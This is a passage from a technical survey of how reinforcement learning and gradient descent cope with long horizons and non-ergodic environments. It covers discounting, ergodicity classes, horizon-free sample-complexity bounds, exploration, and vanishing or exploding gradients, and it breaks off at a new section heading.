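# Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Descent on Long Horizons and in Non-Ergodic Environments

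## What horizon and ergodicity mean in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. The agent tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time, without being shown the correct action. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play Go and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to train language models that reason and use software tools. In most of these systems, a neural network chooses the actions, and gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps.

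Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) observe in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* that much of the progress in reinforcement learning has come in virtual environments, while real-world uses such as robotics have lagged behind. In a simulator, a run can be short, and an agent that fails can try again. Long horizons and non-ergodicity make an environment more difficult. A long horizon means the agent must coordinate its actions over many steps to reach the goal. Non-ergodicity means, loosely, that what happens to one agent over a long time differs from the average over many agents or attempts. Both terms have several technical meanings, and claims about what reinforcement learning can do often depend on which one is meant.

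### A robot that collects cans

In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe an office robot that collects empty drink cans. Its battery is either full or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when its battery is low it can also return to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it, and the reward is −3. Sutton and Barto leave the other quantities as symbols. For illustration, suppose that a search yields 3 cans and a wait yields 1, and that a search has a 50% chance of running a full battery down to low and a 50% chance of running a low battery flat.

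This is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (here, the two charge levels), actions, rewards, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards along one run. With the numbers above, the best long-run policy is to search when the battery is full and recharge when it is low, which collects an average of 2 cans per step. Always searching collects 1.5, and always waiting collects 1.

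Many tasks break into episodes, such as plays of a game. After each episode, a reset returns the agent to a starting state, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. In the classic task of balancing a pole on a cart, the pole is reset to vertical after every fall. A robot with a long working life has no natural episodes, so Sutton and Barto call its task continuing.

### Two uses of gradient descent

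Gradient descent reduces an error L that depends smoothly on parameters w. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the error changes with each parameter, and the procedure takes a small step in the direction in which the error falls fastest:

w ← w − α∇L(w)

where α is the step size. The steps stay small because the parameters have to serve all states at once, and wiping out the error on one example would spoil the fit on others. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the procedure converges to a local optimum, a point that no small change improves. A much better set of parameters may exist far away, and the guarantee does not cover it.

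Policy gradient methods apply the idea to the policy itself, climbing the expected return instead of descending an error. In the simplest version the robot completes a run, adds up the return, and shifts its parameters so that the actions it took become more probable, in proportion to that return. Actions that tend to accompany high returns gain ground over many runs. For a continuing task the textbook formula for the gradient is

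∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)

Here J is the average reward per step, d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s, and Q(s,a) measures how much reward follows when the agent takes action a in s.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the return to expect from each state, called its value, and updates the estimates without waiting for the run to finish. Suppose the robot's current estimates are 10 for a full battery and 8 for a low one, and next-step value has a weight of 0.9. Starting with a full battery, the robot searches, finds 3 cans and ends up with a low battery. The target for the full-battery estimate is then 3 + 0.9 × 8 = 10.2, and a step size of 0.1 moves the estimate from 10 to 10.02. Learning from each transition helps when episodes are very long or never end, but the target depends on another estimate. With a neural network, the estimate and the target depend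 on the same parameters, and TD learning ignores how changing those parameters affects the target. For that reason, Sutton and Barto call it a "semi-gradient" method and not true gradient descent.

### The effective horizon

The rewards of an endless run can add up to infinity, so the usual return gives later rewards less weight:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and near 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, any γ below 1 keeps the return finite when rewards are bounded and gives strong convergence guarantees to the standard methods for computing values.

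A reward of 1 at every step produces a return of 1/(1−γ), and practitioners treat this number as the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, about 100 for γ = 0.99 and about 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Rewards beyond this horizon still count, since at γ = 0.99 the first 100 steps carry only some 63 per cent of the total weight. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which counts the steps needed until the remaining weight falls below a chosen tolerance. For γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 1 per cent, that takes 459 steps. At the same γ, a reward 1,000 steps away lies well beyond both horizons and counts for about 0.00004 of its value, so it would have to be some 23,000 times as large as an immediate reward to weigh the same.

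The discount factor can therefore change which policy is best. When the can-collecting robot's battery is low, its best policy is to recharge if γ is above 0.4. Below 0.4, its best policy is to wait where it is forever, even though this earns half as much in the long run. The best choice can also change more than once as γ rises. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork with one branch that pays 0, then 50, then −50. An agent takes that branch only at intermediate values of γ, because a very short horizon leaves out the 50 and a long one also includes the loss.

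A task's horizon is how far ahead the agent must coordinate its actions. It is separate from the agent's effective horizon, which the designer sets by choosing γ. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that for every effective horizon some task needs a longer one, so no fixed γ below 1 suits every task. If a task is certain to end, the designer can set γ to 1 and count all rewards equally. In continuing tasks, the designer can drop discounting and maximise the average reward per step, and ergodicity matters for this objective.

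### Ergodic, communicating and multichain environments

Under a fixed policy, the agent moves between states with fixed probabilities. It eventually leaves some states for good. The rest form one or more recurring sets, and once the agent enters such a set, it moves among its states forever. Researchers classify MDPs by how many recurring sets their policies produce.

| Class | Condition | Consequence |
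|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Every fixed policy settles into one recurring set | The starting state and early actions have only a temporary effect |
| Communicating | For any two states, some policy leads from one to the other | An agent can stay stuck under a bad policy, but a change of policy frees it |
| Weakly communicating | As above, apart from some states that every policy leaves for good | The best achievable long-run average is the same from every start |
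| Multichain | At least one policy has two or more recurring sets | Under that policy, long-run reward can depend on the start |

Usage varies somewhat. In *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, Lee and Ryu (2026) also require that no policy runs through an ergodic MDP's states in a fixed cycle, and they call every MDP "multichain". The table and *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) use "multichain" in a narrower sense that excludes some MDPs.

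The can-collecting robot is communicating because it can move back and forth between its two charge levels by searching and recharging. It is not ergodic, because a robot that always waits keeps whatever charge it started with. That policy has two recurring sets, which makes the robot multichain in the narrow sense even though nothing in its world is irreversible. Without the option to wait, it would be ergodic. If it could still wait but was not rescued when its battery went flat, it would no longer be even weakly communicating, because no policy would lead out of the flat state.

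Ergodicity is a strong requirement because it must hold under every policy. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) shows that joining two ergodic environments by a passage in each direction generally produces one that is not ergodic, since some policy never uses the passages. Ergodicity is also hard to check. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) cites Tsitsiklis's proof that deciding whether every policy of a given MDP has a single recurring set is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

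Theorists have nevertheless relied on the assumption. Sutton and Barto use it to argue that discounting cannot define the goal of a continuing task when the agent uses approximate values. Averaging the discounted returns over all the states that a policy visits counts each reward once at every possible delay, so the result is the average reward multiplied by 1/(1−γ). Policies therefore rank the same for every γ.

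The policy gradient formula given earlier also needs the assumption, or the slightly weaker one that every policy has a single recurring set. Lee and Ryu found no earlier version of the formula for general multichain MDPs, so they supplied one. Their formula adds a second sum over the states that the agent eventually leaves for good, weighting each action there by the long-run average reward that follows it. This sum is zero if every policy has a single recurring set, because all actions then lead to the same long-run average. When an early action determines the long-run average, the second sum accounts for this effect, which the older formula omits.

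The guarantee is limited when mistakes are irreversible, because it compares the learned policy only with policies that give every action some probability above zero, as neural networks with the usual output layer do. In the example of the robot that nobody rescues, any such policy sometimes searches on a low battery, so the battery eventually runs flat for good and the long-run average reward is zero. A policy that never searches on a low battery earns 2 cans per step forever, but the guarantee leaves it out of the comparison. Making the fatal action very rare only postpones the loss, though that may be enough over a finite working life.

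### Three meanings of "non-ergodic"

Writers use the word for traps, for misleading averages and for changing dynamics, and an environment can have any of these without the others.

A trap is a state, or set of states, that the agent cannot leave and where it cannot get high reward. The robot's flat battery, with no one to rescue it, is an example. Traps are a property of the MDP's transitions, but resets hide them. If the robot is returned to its base after every training run, a flat battery only lowers the score for that run.

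Whether an average is misleading depends on the reward process. A reward process is ergodic if the average along one endless run equals the average over many runs at any single step. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1 per cent risk that the robot is destroyed, while a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, yet a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually. A longer horizon is enough to correct the error here, because on these figures the safe route has the higher expected total over 23 or more trips. A longer horizon does not help in a repeated coin-toss bet that multiplies the agent's wealth, where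 the expected return keeps growing while almost every player is ruined.

The delivery robot has both a trap and a misleading average, but states can be non-ergodic even when rewards are ergodic. For example, if a can-collecting robot always waits, its charge level never changes, so its states are not ergodic. Its rewards are still ergodic because it collects 1 can per step at either charge level.

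An ergodic MDP does not guarantee that rewards are ergodic from the first step. Suppose a thousand robots with no waiting option start with full batteries and follow the best policy. Their average reward is 3 on the first step, 1.5 on the second and 2.25 on the third, and it gradually approaches 2, which is any one robot's average over an endless run. Baumann and colleagues prove that the two averages agree at every step if the starting states follow the policy's long-run distribution, which here means that two thirds of the robots start with full batteries and one third with low. From any other start, they prove only that the averages agree in the limit, provided the policy has one recurring set of states and no fixed cycle. Both results also require the reward to depend only on the current transition, which is not true of a bet whose stakes grow with past winnings.

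In the remaining sense, an environment is non-ergodic because its dynamics change. The office may move, the battery may age, or people may stop leaving cans about. A policy that was right last month is then wrong, even though the robot has not become stuck anywhere. An environment can also look non-stationary when its rules are fixed. Baumann and colleagues mention worlds too complex for the agent to model and worlds that contain other learning agents, whose behaviour shifts as they learn.

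### Three questions in one

Whether reinforcement learning and gradient descent can produce competent agents in such environments is really three questions.

One question is whether gradient-based training can find long-horizon behaviour at all. The trainer can use as many runs and resets as the budget allows, so a fatal error during training wastes only time. The obstacles are the number of samples needed, the strength of the gradient signal and the accuracy of the value estimates.

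An agent may be unable to learn such behaviour within a single life, without resets. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) notes that one run in a multichain MDP may not yield data from all the relevant states, so several runs may be necessary. An agent with only one run and no prior knowledge may have no safe way to find out which action is fatal. The Heaven or Hell problem is the purest form of this difficulty, with a single irreversible choice.

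The question of transfer is whether an agent's behaviour carries over to environments or horizons that it did not encounter in training. It concerns what the agent has learned more than how it learned it.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A robot that has run its battery flat ten thousand times in a simulator can learn never to search on low charge, which it could not have learned by trial and error in an office where nobody would rescue it. The same robot may still fail in a building where the charger is two floors away. Similarly, a proof that no agent can learn safely from nothing in a single life does not show whether an agent trained beforehand would do well in that life.

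## How many samples a long horizon requires

To judge whether an algorithm is at fault for failing on long tasks, it helps to know how much experience the best possible learner would need. Theorists measure this by sample complexity, the number of episodes an agent must play before it finds a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. If sample complexity rose steeply with the horizon, even the best training method would need many episodes to learn long tasks.

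The baseline is the shortest possible task, a contextual bandit, in which each episode ends after the agent sees a state, takes one action and receives a reward. With S states and A actions, a learner needs at least on the order of SA/ε² episodes, because it must try the actions in each state often enough to average out the noise in the rewards. For 10 states, 2 actions and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 episodes, ignoring constant factors.

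A fair comparison also needs a common reward scale, so theorists keep the total reward of an episode between 0 and 1 however many steps it has. If each step could give a reward of 1 instead, the total for a 1,000-step task could reach 1,000, and an error of 0.1 would be one part in 10,000 of that total.

### The conjecture and its refutation

Jiang and Agarwal raised the question in *Open Problem* (2018). Long horizons were considered difficult, yet the latest bounds on sample complexity depended on the horizon only superficially. Jiang and Agarwal suspected that technical assumptions in the proofs had hidden this difficulty. For instance, many proofs assumed that the reward at each step is at most 1/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode, which rules out a long task with one large reward at the end.

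They conjectured a lower bound on the number of episodes an agent needs when only the total reward is limited. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) states this bound as on the order of SAH/ε² episodes. In the example above, a 1,000-step task would then take 2 million episodes instead of 2,000. The upper bounds known at the time could not settle the conjecture, because they contained extra terms that grew with H and were informative only when the number of episodes far exceeded the number of steps in each. In control problems, the interesting case is often one with far more steps per episode than episodes.

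Wang, Du, Yang and Kakade refuted the conjecture in 2020 with an algorithm whose sample complexity grows only as the cube of log H. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) describes the two ideas behind that algorithm.

One approach is to search a small set of policies. The best action can depend on how many steps remain, so an environment with S states, A actions and H steps has A^(SH) deterministic policies, or 2^10,000 for 10 states, 2 actions and 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues instead rounded all possible transition probabilities and rewards to a fine grid and took the optimal policies of every environment on the grid. The true environment lies close to some grid point, so at least one of these policies is nearly optimal. The number of episodes needed to reliably compare the policies in a set depends on the logarithm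 of the set's size, which grows in proportion to log H for the smaller set, rather than H for the full set.

The other idea is to evaluate every policy from the same data. The outcome of an action in a given state does not depend on which policy chose it or at which step, so the agent can reuse recorded transitions to simulate policies it has never played. If each policy needed its own episodes, even the smaller set would be too large to evaluate.

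Lengthening a task from 1,000 steps to a million doubles log H, so the factor log³H rises only eightfold. The algorithm is impractical because its running time is exponential, but the result shows that a modest number of episodes provides enough data to identify a good policy.

The count is in episodes, however, and a longer episode contains more data. Li and colleagues note that any algorithm needs a number of individual transitions at least proportional to H. A task with episodes ten times as long can take the same number of episodes to learn, but the agent then takes ten times as many steps in total.

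### Removing the horizon altogether

Zhang, Ji and Du's 2020 paper also supplied the first efficient algorithm with a logarithmic dependence on the horizon. It relies on optimism. The agent estimates the value of each action as

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) + b(s,a)

where P̂ is the estimated probability of reaching the next state s′, V is the estimated value of that state, and b is a bonus that shrinks as the agent gathers more data on action a in state s. The agent then follows the policy that looks best under these inflated values. If the policy is as good as it looks, the agent collects a high return. If not, the agent obtains the data that correct the estimate.

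Li and colleagues removed the horizon from the bound by using stationary policies, which choose an action from the state alone and ignore the time remaining. Such policies can be much worse than the best time-dependent policy, but they are good enough for collecting data. With S states and A actions, there are A^S stationary policies, regardless of the horizon. The algorithm runs through all of them. With 2 actions, that means 1,024 policies for 10 states and more than 10³⁰ for 100 states.

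*Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) avoids this exponential dependence. Proofs for earlier optimistic methods sum terms of the form 1/N, where N is the number of previous visits to a state-action pair. The sum grows like the logarithm of the total visits, and an agent may visit the same pair at almost every step of an episode, so the bound depends on log H, where H is the horizon. The 2022 algorithm first explores each pair until N is large enough relative to the most visits any policy could produce. The sum then depends on the ratio of the final visit count to the count after this exploration, and the horizon cancels.

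The newest result, *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reduces the main term to that of a contextual bandit. The proof uses the fact that a state's best achievable return can only fall as time runs out. Suppose one rounds the values of 10 states down to hundredths. Each value can drop at most 100 times, so the table of values can change at most 1,000 times, even in an episode of a billion steps. The proof then has to control errors for about 1,000 tables instead of a billion. Simple rounding introduces additional errors, and Zhou and colleagues had to treat values close to the average separately.

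Each improvement comes with higher powers of S and A. The figures below omit constants and logarithms, and the last column assumes 10 states, 2 actions and ε = 0.1.

| Result | Year | Dependence on H | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2020 | Powers of log H | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | 1.6 billion |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2020 | Powers of log H | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | 4,000 |
| Li and colleagues | 2021 | None | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ | About 10¹⁸ if the exponent is S |
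| Zhang and colleagues | 2022 | None | S⁹A³/ε² | 800 billion |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2026 | None | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | 8 billion |
| Contextual bandit, lower bound | – | None | SA/ε² | 2,000 |

Log H grows slowly and is only about 14 at a million steps, so the 2020 optimistic algorithm has by far the better guarantee for any horizon a trainer is likely to meet. The later results, which remove the logarithm, are mainly of theoretical interest. They are also upper bounds, so the true requirement may be much lower. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm can eliminate the large start-up term S⁸A³/ε, or whether some start-up requirement beyond that of a contextual bandit is unavoidable.

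### What the bounds assume

All these bounds hold the number of states, S, fixed while the horizon, H, grows. That suits the can-collecting robot, which has two charge levels however long its shift. A task with a thousand distinct stages, however, needs at least a thousand states. The bounds still apply to such tasks, but S grows with H, which increases the number of episodes in the guarantee. If the agent must remember everything that has happened, each possible history becomes a separate state and S can grow exponentially with H.

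The transition probabilities must also be the same at every step. If they vary with the step number, the agent has H sets of probabilities to learn. Zhang and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that the regret, the reward lost while learning, then has an unavoidable extra factor of √H. The usual conversion from regret to episodes turns this into a factor of H in the number of episodes, the same growth that Jiang and Agarwal had conjectured for the easier case where the probabilities don't vary.

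Finally, the agent gets a reset after every episode, so none of these results protects an agent that has a single life.

Some of the theory also covers environments with too many states to list. In *Computationally Efficient Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, Zhou and Gu (2022) study environments whose transition probabilities are a weighted combination of d known models. The agent has to learn only the d weights, so the bound does not depend on the number of states, and it depends on the horizon only through logarithms. Their algorithm is computationally efficient, but it requires the d models in advance.

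### Random and directed exploration

The favourable bounds depend on how the agent explores. Suppose a task has two actions per step, only one sequence of H actions earns a reward at the end, and any wrong action ends the run. An agent that chooses actions at random succeeds with probability 2^−H, which is about one in a million at H = 20 and one in 10³⁰ at H = 100. Every run before the first success returns zero, so the agent can't tell from the returns which actions were right.

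An optimistic agent that can observe its position in the sequence needs far fewer runs. It gives every untried action the highest possible value, so in each run it returns to the furthest position it has reached and tries a new action there. A wrong guess uses up one run but reveals the right action by elimination. The agent makes at most one wrong guess per position, so it succeeds within H + 1 runs, which is 21 runs for H = 20 and 101 for H = 100.

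Zhou and colleagues use the same principle in their algorithm for noisy environments. Their agent assigns a value of 1, the maximum return, to any state-action pair on which it has too little data. When its plan leads to such a pair, it abandons the plan and spends the rest of the episode exploring. To leave time for this, it plans for slightly fewer steps than the episode contains. This reduces the best achievable return only slightly when there are few states. With 10 states, cutting one step from a 1,000-step task lowers it by at most about 1 per cent.

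Directed exploration, however, requires some information about where to look. Suppose that the agent chooses between two actions at each of H steps, and that nothing before the final reward distinguishes a good start from a bad one. The agent then has to test whole sequences, and on average it will try about half of the 2^H possibilities. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, identify this kind of needle-in-a-haystack search as the basis of a well-known proof that reinforcement learning can be intractable when the agent's representation of the environment is slightly wrong. The features in that proof allow an accurate approximation of the rewards, in a certain sense, but don't help the agent decide where to look. The difficulty in such cases comes from the lack of intermediate information, and a longer horizon makes it worse because each added step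 doubles the number of sequences.

### When a network replaces the table

An agent that uses a table can count how often it has tried each action in each state. When the states are camera images or text, the agent may never meet the same one twice, so it has to generalise from similar ones. A neural network can do this, but it makes it harder to tell what the agent still does not know.

Theorists often measure this difficulty by the eluder dimension. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022) defines it roughly as the length of the longest sequence of points in which, at each point, a function can fit all the earlier ones and still be wrong. For linear functions of d features, it grows only slightly faster than d. After that many wrong predictions, the agent has essentially learned the function.

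Even very simple neural networks can have a large eluder dimension, D. *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a lower bound on D of order ε^−(d−1) for a one-layer network with d inputs. The standard regret bound for optimistic methods over T steps is √(DT). With ε = 1/T, this regret bound is at least of order T^(d/2), which grows at least as fast as T when d ≥ 2. An agent that never learned anything would satisfy such a bound, so the bound doesn't show that an optimistic agent learns.

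*Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Yang and Ma, 2021) proves that finding the best action can require a number of samples exponential in the number of inputs. This worst case arises even in one-step tasks with noise-free rewards, when a network with one hidden layer determines the reward. Optimism can waste samples even when the true reward is a linear function, because a flexible class of networks always contains some that fit the data and predict a high reward for actions the agent has not yet tried, so the agent keeps trying those actions. Dong and colleagues therefore drop optimism and aim for a local optimum, which they can guarantee with far fewer samples. For reinforcement learning, their guarantee covers only deterministic environments that meet certain smoothness conditions.

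These are worst cases, and Dong and colleagues note that methods with learned neural models often need few samples in practice. Their hardness result also applies to single-step tasks, so the difficulty it identifies comes from flexible function classes rather than long horizons. When there are few states and resets are available, a learner can master a very long task in about as many episodes as a short one. But practitioners seldom use the algorithms that achieve this. Policy gradient methods usually explore by sampling from the policy's own action probabilities, which can be close to random play at the start of training, and they can converge slowly even when rewards are not rare. If learning is slow on a long task with informative states, the training algorithm is therefore the first cause to consider.

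## How the gradient signal weakens over long horizons

An optimistic agent can learn a long task quickly because it keeps track of what it has not yet tried. Policy gradient methods do not. They sample runs from the current policy and make the actions in the better runs more likely. This works only if the current policy sometimes succeeds and a success helps identify the actions that caused it. Both conditions are harder to meet when runs are long.

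### One reward for many actions

The simplest policy gradient method, REINFORCE, estimates the gradient from sampled runs. Let P(τ) be the probability that the current policy produces the run τ, and let R(τ) be the return of that run. The expected return is J = Σ P(τ)R(τ). Because ∇P = P∇log P, its gradient is

∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ)

This is an average over runs, so the trainer can estimate it by letting the agent play. P(τ) is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out because they do not depend on the policy's parameters. A single run then gives the estimate

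g = R Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The trainer can compute this without a model of the environment, but the same number R multiplies the term for every action in the run, whether the action helped, did harm or made no difference.

Suppose only one action in a run of 100 affects the reward. The other 99 actions' terms in the gradient estimate average out to zero over many runs, but each adds variance to the estimate from a single run. If all the terms are of similar size, the trainer needs roughly 100 times as many runs to estimate the gradient as accurately as in a one-step task.

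Language models have especially long runs because each token (a word or part of a word) counts as an action. *ARCA* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which an external check, such as a set of unit tests, gives one reward for a whole answer. That single reward can multiply the gradient terms for thousands of tokens.

Subtracting a baseline from R reduces the noise and leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training reasoning models, has the model attempt each task several times, then subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every action in a run still gets the same credit. Estimating a separate value for each step would give finer credit, but errors in those estimates cause other problems.

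### When almost every run fails

Rare success is a worse problem than the noise from irrelevant actions, which grows only in proportion to the length of the run. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of taking the right action at each step, and a single mistake ruins the run. Over 50 steps, it succeeds about once in 194 runs. If the agent attempts each task 64 times, only about 28 per cent of these groups of 64 runs contain a success. In the other groups, every run has the same reward, so no run differs from the average and the agent learns nothing from them.

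| Reliability per step | Steps | Runs that succeed | Groups of 64 with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 1 in 194 | 28% |
| 95% | 50 | 1 in 13 | 99% |
| 90% | 100 | 1 in 37,600 | 0.2% |
| 99% | 100 | 1 in 2.7 | Almost 100% |

A small gain in reliability can therefore make a useless task useful for training, and making a task longer can have the opposite effect. Trainers often discard the uninformative groups. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained language-model agents with GRPO, and discarding these groups left 8 to 20 groups of 16 runs in each batch.

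A group with one success in 64 runs still gives a crude signal. After the usual scaling, each action in the successful run gets a weight of about 7.9, and each action in the failed runs gets about −0.13. If a failed run went wrong at step 30, the 29 correct actions before the mistake receive the same penalty as the mistake itself. Over many groups, training still favors correct actions over mistakes, because successful runs contain only correct actions.

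The same difficulty arises when a model must find several pieces of evidence before it can answer a question. *LongRLVR* (2026) proves that a reward for the final answer alone gives vanishing gradients for choosing the right passages from a long text. Suppose the answer requires five passages and the model selects each 10 per cent of the time. Selecting one affects the reward only if the model has also selected the other four, which happens once in 10,000 attempts. *LongRLVR* adds a reward for each relevant passage, so the model can learn to select one before it reliably selects the rest.

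### Failure with exact gradients

Larger batches reduce sampling noise, but two theoretical results show that a policy gradient can fail even if the trainer computes it exactly.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal et al., 2019) analyses a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end. One of the agent's four actions moves it forward. If the policy gives that action a probability below 1/4 in every state, and the chain is long enough, the size of the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). For H = 1,000, this bound is about 10⁻¹¹⁹, far below the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number. The second derivatives are just as small at this length, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions do not help.

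The gradient in the chain is tiny because the policy almost never reaches the reward, so it doesn't indicate that the policy is close to a local optimum, as a tiny gradient often does. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this difficulty is specific to policy gradient methods, since algorithms with directed exploration can solve the chain with a polynomial number of samples. It also depends on starting every run at the beginning of the chain. For a simple tabular version of gradient ascent, they prove that a polynomial number of updates is enough if the starting states cover the states that the best policy visits. A trainer with a simulator can sometimes arrange such starting states.

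Starting states with good coverage are not enough for the softmax policies that most neural networks use, in which an output layer converts a score for each action into probabilities. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct an MDP with at most three actions per state. Runs start in every state with equal probability, the initial policy chooses evenly among the actions, and the gradients are exact. Even so, with S states and step size α, the method needs at least on the order of

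(1/α) · S^(2^(c/(1−γ)))

updates to come within 0.07 of the best average value, where c is a positive constant. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), appears in an exponent of an exponent.

This growth occurs because the agent learns how to act in a chain of states, one after another. Each state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time taken by the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if the first state takes 1,000 updates, the state twenty places later takes at least about 10¹⁷³. The MDP is constructed as a worst case, and Li, Wei and colleagues do not give a value for c, so the theorem does not predict how long training will take on an ordinary task.

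Softmax policies can be slow to learn because the update to an action's score is proportional to the action's current probability. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes how a policy can get stuck as a result, using a one-step task with three actions and rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the policy chooses them with probabilities of 1, 94 and 5 per cent. Its average reward is 0.861, so the first two actions are both better than average. The best action's score rises at 0.01 × 0.139 = 0.0014, while the second-best action's score rises at 0.94 × 0.039 = 0.037, about 26 times as fast. The policy therefore becomes more likely to choose the second-best action before it eventually shifts to the best one. Mei and Osband found that the standard method needed more than 7,000 updates to escape from one bad starting point with the same rewards.

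### Update rules that escape

One solution is the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities instead of the parameters. For a softmax table, the update is

π(a|s) ← π(a|s) exp(αA(s,a)/(1−γ)) / Z

where A(s,a), the advantage, is how much better action a is than the policy's average in state s, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The change in an action's score no longer shrinks when the action is rare or the agent seldom visits the state. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of updates then grows only as 1/((1−γ)²ε), where ε is the permitted error, and does not depend on the number of states. Li, Wei and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain the practical success of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), two standard training methods related to the natural gradient.

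Another solution is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for remaining random and keeps action probabilities from collapsing too early. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) used exact gradients to study a policy stuck in a flat region, and found that none of the sampled changes to its parameters improved the return. With the bonus, many directions led upwards. *MADE* (2021) found that a bonus for visiting less explored regions led quickly to the best policy on the chain analysed by Agarwal and colleagues, and appeared to outperform entropy bonuses there.

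Cen and colleagues (2020) combine the natural gradient with an entropy bonus in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*. With a suitable step size, the number of updates needed to reach error ε grows as (1/(1−γ)) log(1/ε). At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this is about 230 updates, compared with 100,000 for the natural gradient alone, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The combined method converges to the policy that maximizes return plus the bonus, which may not be the policy with the highest return.

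Mei and Osband change the weights of the actions. Their method reduces the influence of actions that are both rare and worse than average, and its limiting form ignores every action that is worse than average. In the example above, the best action's score then rises slightly faster than the second-best action's. The limiting form's time to escape such a trap depends only on the logarithm of the initial ratio between the two actions' probabilities. They also give a counterexample in which the method gets stuck when several states share parameters, as they do in any neural network. Still, in a test with a small network that classified handwritten digits, the method recovered from bad starting points faster than the standard one.

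The convergence guarantees for these methods mostly assume exact advantages. In the 50-step example, 72 per cent of the groups contain no success, so their estimated advantages are all zero and remain zero when multiplied by a better matrix or weight. An entropy bonus would still change the policy, but only by making it more random. Better update rules can therefore remove the exponential delay in optimisation without making successes more common in the data.

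### Differentiating through time

REINFORCE does not differentiate through the environment, but some methods do, for example by using a differentiable physics simulator or a learned model of the environment. Training an agent with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, also requires derivatives through that memory. Backpropagation through time, which computes these derivatives, has a separate problem with long horizons.

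If each state hₜ is a function of the previous one, the effect of the first state on the last is a product of derivatives:

∂h_T/∂h₀ = (∂h_T/∂h_{T−1}) ⋯ (∂h₂/∂h₁)(∂h₁/∂h₀)

If each step multiplies the gradient by 0.9, 100 steps multiply it by about 0.00003, and the early steps have almost no influence on the update. If the factor is 1.1, 100 steps multiply the gradient by about 14,000, and a small change in an early step dominates the update. With many state variables, the factors are matrices, but their product shrinks or grows in the same way.

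*Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) showed that vanishing gradients are hard to avoid in an ordinary recurrent network. To store information reliably, the network must damp small disturbances to its state, but this also shrinks the derivatives it needs to learn what to store. Later architectures weaken this conflict. Gated recurrent networks can keep the per-step gradient factor for a stored value close to 1, and transformers can attend directly to an earlier token, so the gradient does not have to pass through every step in between.

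Exploding gradients are harder to avoid if the environment itself is chaotic. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz et al., 2021) traces failures in physics simulations, recurrent networks and learned optimisers to chaos. If a small difference doubles at each step, it grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ in 50 steps. Even an exact derivative may then apply only very close to the current parameters and give no useful direction for a step of practical size. Clipping a large gradient limits the step but does not correct its direction. Differentiating through fewer steps avoids the explosion, but the gradient then leaves out later consequences.

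Metz and colleagues therefore recommend considering methods that estimate the gradient from returns alone, even where exact derivatives are available. These methods average over random variations in the policy or its parameters, which smooths out the fine structure. REINFORCE has this advantage too, but noise and rare success are still problems for it.

### Training on longer tasks by degrees

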